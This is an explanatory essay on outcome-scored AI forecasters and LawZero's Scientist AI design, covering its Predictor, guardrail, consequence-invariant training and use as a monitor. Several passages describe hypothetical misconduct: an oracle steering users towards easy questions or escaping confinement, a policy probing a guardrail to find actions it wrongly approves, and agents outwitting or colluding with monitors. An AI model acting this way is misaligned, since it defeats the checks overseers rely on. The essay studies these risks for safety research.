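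Newer systems vary in how well they meet these conditions. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a proposer explores simulated environments and builds long tasks with checkpoints that the training code can verify. The method beat the strongest competing self-play method by 18.67 points on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks. The proposer in *SCOPE* (2026) writes open-ended questions from documents. Given a text about the cargo ship El Faro, it first asked which hurricane was near the ship when it sank and how many crew members died. Two rounds later it asked whether the loss was unavoidable or a preventable failure. That question is more interesting, but it has no answer that a program can check. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a language model as the judge for its self-written tasks, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that such rewards can be no better than the judge.

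### Questions about the future

Forecasts of real events can be scored against what happened, rather than against answers written by a model. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model searches for evidence about an open question and gives a probability *p*. Once the outcome *z* is known (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), the model's reward is −(*p* − *z*)², the negative of the squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score.

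A reward of this kind can train almost exactly as an ordinary loss does. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) considers a model that picks option *a* with probability *p*ₐ and receives *c*ₐ − *p*ₐ, where *c*ₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average policy-gradient update is then

Σ *p*ₐ(*c*ₐ − *p*ₐ) ∇log *p*ₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (*c*ₐ − *p*ₐ)²,

which is half the step that gradient descent would take to lower the Brier score. As with the captioning network's glances, the reward adds no new aim. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest probabilities are also optimal for an agent that searches before it forecasts, provided that no information about the outcome leaks into its sources. If an article written after the event slips in, the reward will favour finding such articles over forecasting.

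Results so far are positive but modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes had improved Brier scores by 5–10%, though long training could push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In *FutureWorld*, forecasts improved over consecutive days of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model matched larger frontier models in accuracy and gave better-calibrated probabilities. According to the same survey, rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

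The forecasters in these projects don't choose their questions. *AlphaBet* trains on a collection of resolved questions, and another project that the survey describes generated tens of thousands of questions from news reports. *FutureWorld* also penalizes abstaining. A response without a valid probability scores −1, the same as a forecast that is certain and wrong, whereas a forecast of 50% always scores −0.25.

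The score for abstaining affects which questions a forecaster should answer. An honest forecaster's expected reward on a question with a true probability *q* is −*q*(1 − *q*), which is never above zero. If abstaining scored zero, the forecaster would do best to skip every uncertain question. If it scored −0.16, the forecaster would do best to skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, which are often the questions people most want help with.

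An oracle could get the same benefit by steering its users towards easy questions, as Bostrom feared. The explainer *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?* describes a more extreme version, in which the oracle escapes its confinement so that it can ask itself easier questions. The gain could be large. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.20, and a tenth of its questions are coin flips. If its users replaced those with questions whose answers are 99% certain, its average would fall to about 0.176, even though it would be no better at forecasting. That is a 12% improvement, more than the 5–10% from training on outcomes.

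*FutureWorld*'s training doesn't reward such steering, because each update compares several attempts at the same question. An easy question raises the score of every attempt equally, so the benefit cancels out. The incentive would appear if developers rewarded a model for its average score over a long series of conversations, or repeatedly kept whichever version had the best average on the questions its users asked. A version that gave tiresome answers to difficult questions might then get a higher average because people had stopped asking it difficult questions.

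Hudson's remedy is to score each forecast against another forecaster's on the same question, which would remove most of this advantage. If the true probability is 90% and the other forecaster says 60%, an honest forecast gains 0.09 on average. A system that could choose its questions would then look for ones the other forecaster gets wrong, which is useful as long as the system can't influence the other forecast or the event itself.

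## Can a predictor be built so that none of these choices gives it a goal?

A forecaster scored against a rival on the same question gains little by steering people towards easy questions, but this scoring method addresses only one kind of choice. LawZero has proposed a more ambitious design called Scientist AI, which is meant to keep goals out of the predictor at every choice point. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and LawZero's scientific director, set out the safety argument with colleagues in a July 2026 paper. It lists conditions that such a system would have to meet, but reports no experiments.

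The main idea is to train a network that only estimates probabilities, and to leave decisions to ordinary code that people can read.

### The parts of the system

The design starts with a process called *contextualisation*, which turns every source in the data into statements of two kinds. Factual statements cover direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards enters the data as a fact about what the society said in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said engineers would label whole databases at a time, so nobody would have to check each statement.

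The *Predictor* takes a statement *y* and context *x*, and returns a probability that *y* is true. Training moves this probability towards the *Bayesian posterior*, *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *D* is the stored dataset and *P*₀ is the prior. The prior gives each explanation a probability before accounting for the data, and favours simple explanations.

The Predictor learns to explain why someone made a claim, unlike a next-word predictor, which learns to repeat it. In an invented example, a company's website claims that its new pill shortens colds, and the prior chance that the pill works is 10%. The company would probably claim this either way, say with a 90% chance if the pill works and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so the claim raises the estimate only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. If a careful research group made the same claim, and had a 90% chance of making it for a pill that works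 but only a 5% chance for one that doesn't, the estimate would rise to 67%.

A second trained component, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. To estimate whether a regulator will approve the pill, the Explainer might propose "the pill shortens colds". If the Predictor now gives that statement a 40% chance of being true, and puts the chance of approval at 70% if it is true and 10% if it is false, the answer is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. When a source makes a claim, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore gets practice judging whether claims are true, even on subjects where the data contain only people's opinions.

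Answers reach users through a scaffold, which also handles searches and tools. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm *H* is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. This check is the *guardrail*. It calculates

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and logit *p* is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If Δ reaches a threshold *α* that people have chosen, the scaffold withholds the answer.

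LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42 (Δ ≈ 3.7), so the scaffold gives no prediction.

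### Training that ignores consequences

Training is *consequence-invariant* if it never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed predictions. The rule covers good effects as well as bad ones, so developers can't reward the Predictor for preventing harm either. It also covers effects that someone only expects. Bengio and colleagues draw the line as follows:

| Part of training | Allowed | Forbidden |
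|---|---|---|
| Updating the Predictor | Rewarding a good fit to the stored data | Rewarding what happened after an answer, or what someone expects to happen |
| Choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | Comparing accuracy on stored data | Comparing accuracy on events after deployment |
| Questions about the future | Teaching the Predictor what an answer would cause | Changing the answer because of what it would cause |
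| Results of deployed answers | Adding them to the data for a later training run | Feeding them back into the current run |

The earlier bank example shows why the rule about checkpoints matters. Honest forecasts score best on stored data, but in that example announcing certain failure scored better live than the honest forecast did. Developers who kept the version with the better live record would therefore keep the one that made the bank fail 80% of the time.

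The guardrail needs a Predictor that can predict consequences. Developers therefore train it on hypothetical questions that specify the announcement, such as "If the system announced 50%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" Each question has one correct probability, and training doesn't favour one announcement over another. The scaffold later searches for a fixed point, an announcement that would still be correct once people had read it.

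Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If relabelling future events leaves the past and the prior unchanged, the training process must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. Swapping up and down gives an equally plausible world. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from wherever it starts, because its relabelled version would have to steer towards −5.

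The predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap, which matters because a number held near zero is easier to predict. The paper does not settle exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Removing the reward for steering doesn't rule out a Predictor that steers by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They then group Predictors into *loss bands*, so that all those in a band have about the same training loss. Their theorem is

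probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band among the random networks that training starts from. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. The bound applies at every step of training, so it still holds if developers stop training early.

These invented figures show how it works:

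| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Training multiplies this by | Dangerous after training, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Low | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Multiplying *R*_shell (4 per billion) by *C*_bad (50) gives a bound of 200 per billion, or one in five million. The true risk is lower, at most 50 per billion, because the bound combines the worst figures from different bands. If training multiplied the dangerous share in the low band by 100 million, the bound would be 40%, too high to be reassuring.

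The game of Go illustrates what each factor does. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, supposed that one move in a hundred is good enough to beat a reasonable opponent. Someone who picks 100 moves at random then wins with probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Programs trained to win do so routinely, because the reward leads them to strategies that random play would almost never produce. In terms of the bound, such a reward makes *C*_bad enormous, and consequence-invariant training removes it.

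But a network trained only to predict strong players' moves can also play fairly well. Good play is common among networks that predict strong moves accurately, even though it is extremely rare among random networks. So we can't infer much about how rare a behaviour is among networks with low loss from how rare it is among all random networks.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. This sounds more reassuring than the theorem, which compares the trained Predictor with random networks that happen to be equally accurate. Such networks would be highly capable, and they are so rare that nobody could collect a sample to see how many are dangerous.

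### How much of this is proved?

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound follows from their definitions if training multiplies the dangerous share by some finite amount. They also prove that the Bayesian posterior has the symmetry they want. They argue, but don't prove, that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small.

The paper argues that *R*_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

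But a neural network's errors can be far from independent. One mistaken rule, such as treating every affectionate reply as harmless, could produce thousands of them. If one network in 10,000 learned that rule, the dangerous share could be as high as 10⁻⁴. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. The safety argument seems to depend mainly on whether dangerous errors have a simple common cause.

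The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if danger correlated with something it does use, such as gradient size. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features identify dangerous networks, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous examples. These tests could show that a factor is large, but they couldn't establish that it is small.

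The paper relies on several further assumptions:

- **The loss must single out the posterior.** It has to reach zero only when every answer in an enormous family of questions matches the posterior. Rubi and Johannes's problem was that different oracles can fit the same stored data equally well, and this requirement assumes that problem away. The paper doesn't give a formula for such a loss, and real training could check only a small part of the family.
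- **The posterior must recognise the hazards.** The definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's own estimates of harm. If nothing in the data suggests that the cold pill damages the liver, a Predictor that approves it doesn't count as dangerous.
- **Small risks must not add up.** Suppose the guardrail's threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Every answer passes. If the effects add, the answers together raise the log-odds by 5, which turns a 0.1% risk into one of about 13%.

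A simpler result in the appendix does not require *C*_bad to be small. With unlimited computation, the Predictor matches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result still needs the assumptions about accuracy and accumulated risk, and it does not apply to a Predictor trained with finite computation.

### Who trains the Explainer?

The Explainer selects which statements to reason with, so it has a policy over lines of thought. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a trained model but don't specify the algorithm that trains it. Their nearest guidance is in an appendix on tool use, where they say that any learned component for selecting tool calls should count as successful only if it improves the training loss. If developers applied this rule to the Explainer, they would reward it much as Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded thoughts that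 improved a model's predictions of stored text. The stored data can't change in response to what the Explainer proposes, so such a reward adds little pressure towards any aim beyond accurate prediction.

The Explainer could still influence answers through the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, every choice of statement would lead to the same average. But suppose the Explainer had answered the question about the pill by proposing "the regulator has a backlog". The Predictor might give that statement a 50% chance of being true, and put the chance of approval at 15% if it is true and 35% if it is false. The answer would then be 25% instead of 34%.

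Fornasiere and colleagues aren't worried if this component sometimes produces misleading arguments, because a neutral estimator checks them. They compare the arrangement to mathematical proof systems, in which a trustworthy verifier can safely use advice from an untrusted prover. The comparison is weaker when the verifier is a neural network that makes mistakes. Training penalises inconsistencies like the one in the example, so the Explainer's influence should shrink as the Predictor improves. But the Explainer also affects what the Predictor learns, because it chooses the unobserved statements the Predictor trains on.

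### Who selects the next dataset?

The Predictor doesn't request data. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. Developers can add later observations, including what happened after the Predictor's answers were deployed, but only for a new training run. Bengio and colleagues argue that the current run can't reward a Predictor for manipulating data that the run will never use.

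That is convincing for a single run. A series of runs resembles the bank forecaster's yearly refitting, which ended at a consistent forecast without optimizing for a better score. But besides carrying data from one run to the next, developers choose the size of the network, the weight of different questions and the labels for sources. If they keep the settings that produced the most successful Predictors in use, they create an outer loop that selects for consequences.

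The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment results shape the selection of future Predictors, but its formal requirement covers only the loss, the updates and the choice of checkpoint in a training run. Customers also select for consequences when they switch to a forecaster with a better record, and no rule for developers can stop them. Bengio expects the design to benefit from research on continual learning, which updates a model as new information arrives. Continual learning would shorten the gap between runs and make it harder to keep consequences out of training.

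Someone might also choose the data to make an honest Predictor have a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyze such attacks.

### What does the scaffold optimise?

The scaffold explicitly chooses answers based on their consequences. Bengio and colleagues require it to use stated criteria that people have audited, such as calibration on stored data or a low predicted risk of harm.

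One such choice arises when a question has several self-fulfilling answers, as with the bank whose fixed points were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If bank failures count as harm, the paper allows the scaffold to announce 10% because this makes failure least likely. Fornasiere and colleagues had earlier suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the prediction that commits to the least about the future. That might mean announcing 60%, the most uncertain of the three. Both forecasts would be honest, but the bank is six times as likely to fail if the forecast is 60% rather than 10%, so whoever writes the rule helps decide what happens to the bank.

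The scaffold is therefore goal-directed to some degree, since the expected harm explains which answers it releases. Its rule, unlike a trained policy, can't drift towards aims that nobody wrote down. But the scaffold can still exploit the Predictor's errors without anyone intending it. Suppose every action in some group is too risky, but the Predictor wrongly approves one in a hundred. A scaffold that tries ten of these actions at random has about a 10% chance of finding an approved one, and a scaffold that tries 500 has a 99% chance.

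### Would it be accurate enough?

One objection is that a predictor trained to ignore its own influence will be wrong whenever people act on its answers. Heitzig raised this about the counterfactual oracle, which describes a world in which nobody reads the answer. Scientist AI handles the problem better because its hypothetical questions include the effect of each possible announcement. But most of those announcements never happen, so there are few outcomes to check the answers against. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding records from small situations created so that a forecast affects its own outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these hypotheticals accurately is an open problem.

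A system that can't experiment also gives up the efficiency that the clerk with the flood records gained by choosing what to look up, and correlations alone often can't establish what causes what. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio replied that the Predictor can learn from recorded experiments and from the actions of other agents. Once trained, it can also estimate how much information a new experiment would provide. An agent built on top of it could then choose informative experiments, and the guardrail would reject harmful ones. This answers much of the objection, but it does so by moving the choice of experiment into another part of the system.

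Language presents a harder problem. Most verified facts come from mathematics, computer programs and science, while many of the most useful questions concern people. The Predictor would have to apply the factual way of writing to subjects where it has seen almost nothing but claims. Bengio expects that where this fails, the Predictor will be uncertain and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Such answers would make the system cautious but not very useful.

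Bengio was asked in 2025 which part of the plan might be hardest, and he mentioned a more serious failure, in which the meaning of a statement inside the system drifts away from what people mean by it. A confident answer about "harm" could then be about something else. He had arguments against this happening but couldn't rule it out completely. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

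LawZero also makes the opposite claim, that the design could be more capable than current models. Bengio's reasons are that the Explainer breaks arguments into steps that the Predictor can check, and that knowledge of causes carries over better to new situations. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, was sceptical, because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it worked better. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to current methods, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. The paper has since appeared, but the claim about capability still needs to be tested by experiment.

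### Building agents on top

A good Predictor is easy to turn into an agent. For each possible action, a program can use the Predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. If one action has a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of harm, and another has 80% and 0.1%, a program with a 1% limit on harm picks the second. Critics once objected to the plan because this puts a goal back into the system. Bengio now presents it as an advantage, because people choose the goal and can read it in the code.

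A capable policy could learn to get around the guardrail. If trained separately, it might use the guardrail's rejections to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio plans to use the same network for the policy and the guardrail, so that developers can control how both learn. They would then train the policy to avoid actions where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

In April 2026 Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics would give the agent similar guarantees. The July paper doesn't contain that result and leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems or deliberate misuse. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail, so he also calls for international agreements.

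Wiblin reports critics' view that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thought a full-scale model would cost billions. He doesn't expect training to cost much more than for current systems of the same size, since the design can use the same network architectures and raw text.

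LawZero's cheaper plan is to train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch, and to fine-tune larger existing ones. The guarantee applies only to a Predictor that starts from random parameters, so it doesn't cover the fine-tuned ones. LawZero has also found that most open-weight models lose benchmark performance after even slight further training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks. These losses make it hard to show that the new training preserves a model's abilities.

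### Monitoring other systems

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first to monitor agents rather than replace them. It would estimate whether another system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. Among current monitors, Bengio argues, a small classifier may be too simple to catch a clever agent, while a large language model may have the same hidden aims as the system it watches. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Anthropic using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself.

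A monitor trained differently would at least be less likely to side with the agent. Training one to match the agent's abilities would roughly double the cost of training, although Bengio thinks a specialised monitor would cost less. He agreed that the agent could outwit a much less capable monitor.

The safety bound does little to solve this problem because it only limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. An agent seeking approval can still search for ordinary mistakes in a Predictor that has no goals. The paper doesn't cover such adversarial queries, and Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" for an imperfect guardrail. The first monitors would probably also be fine-tuned versions of existing models, to which the theorem doesn't apply. How much to trust them will depend on tests against capable agents that are trying to get past them.
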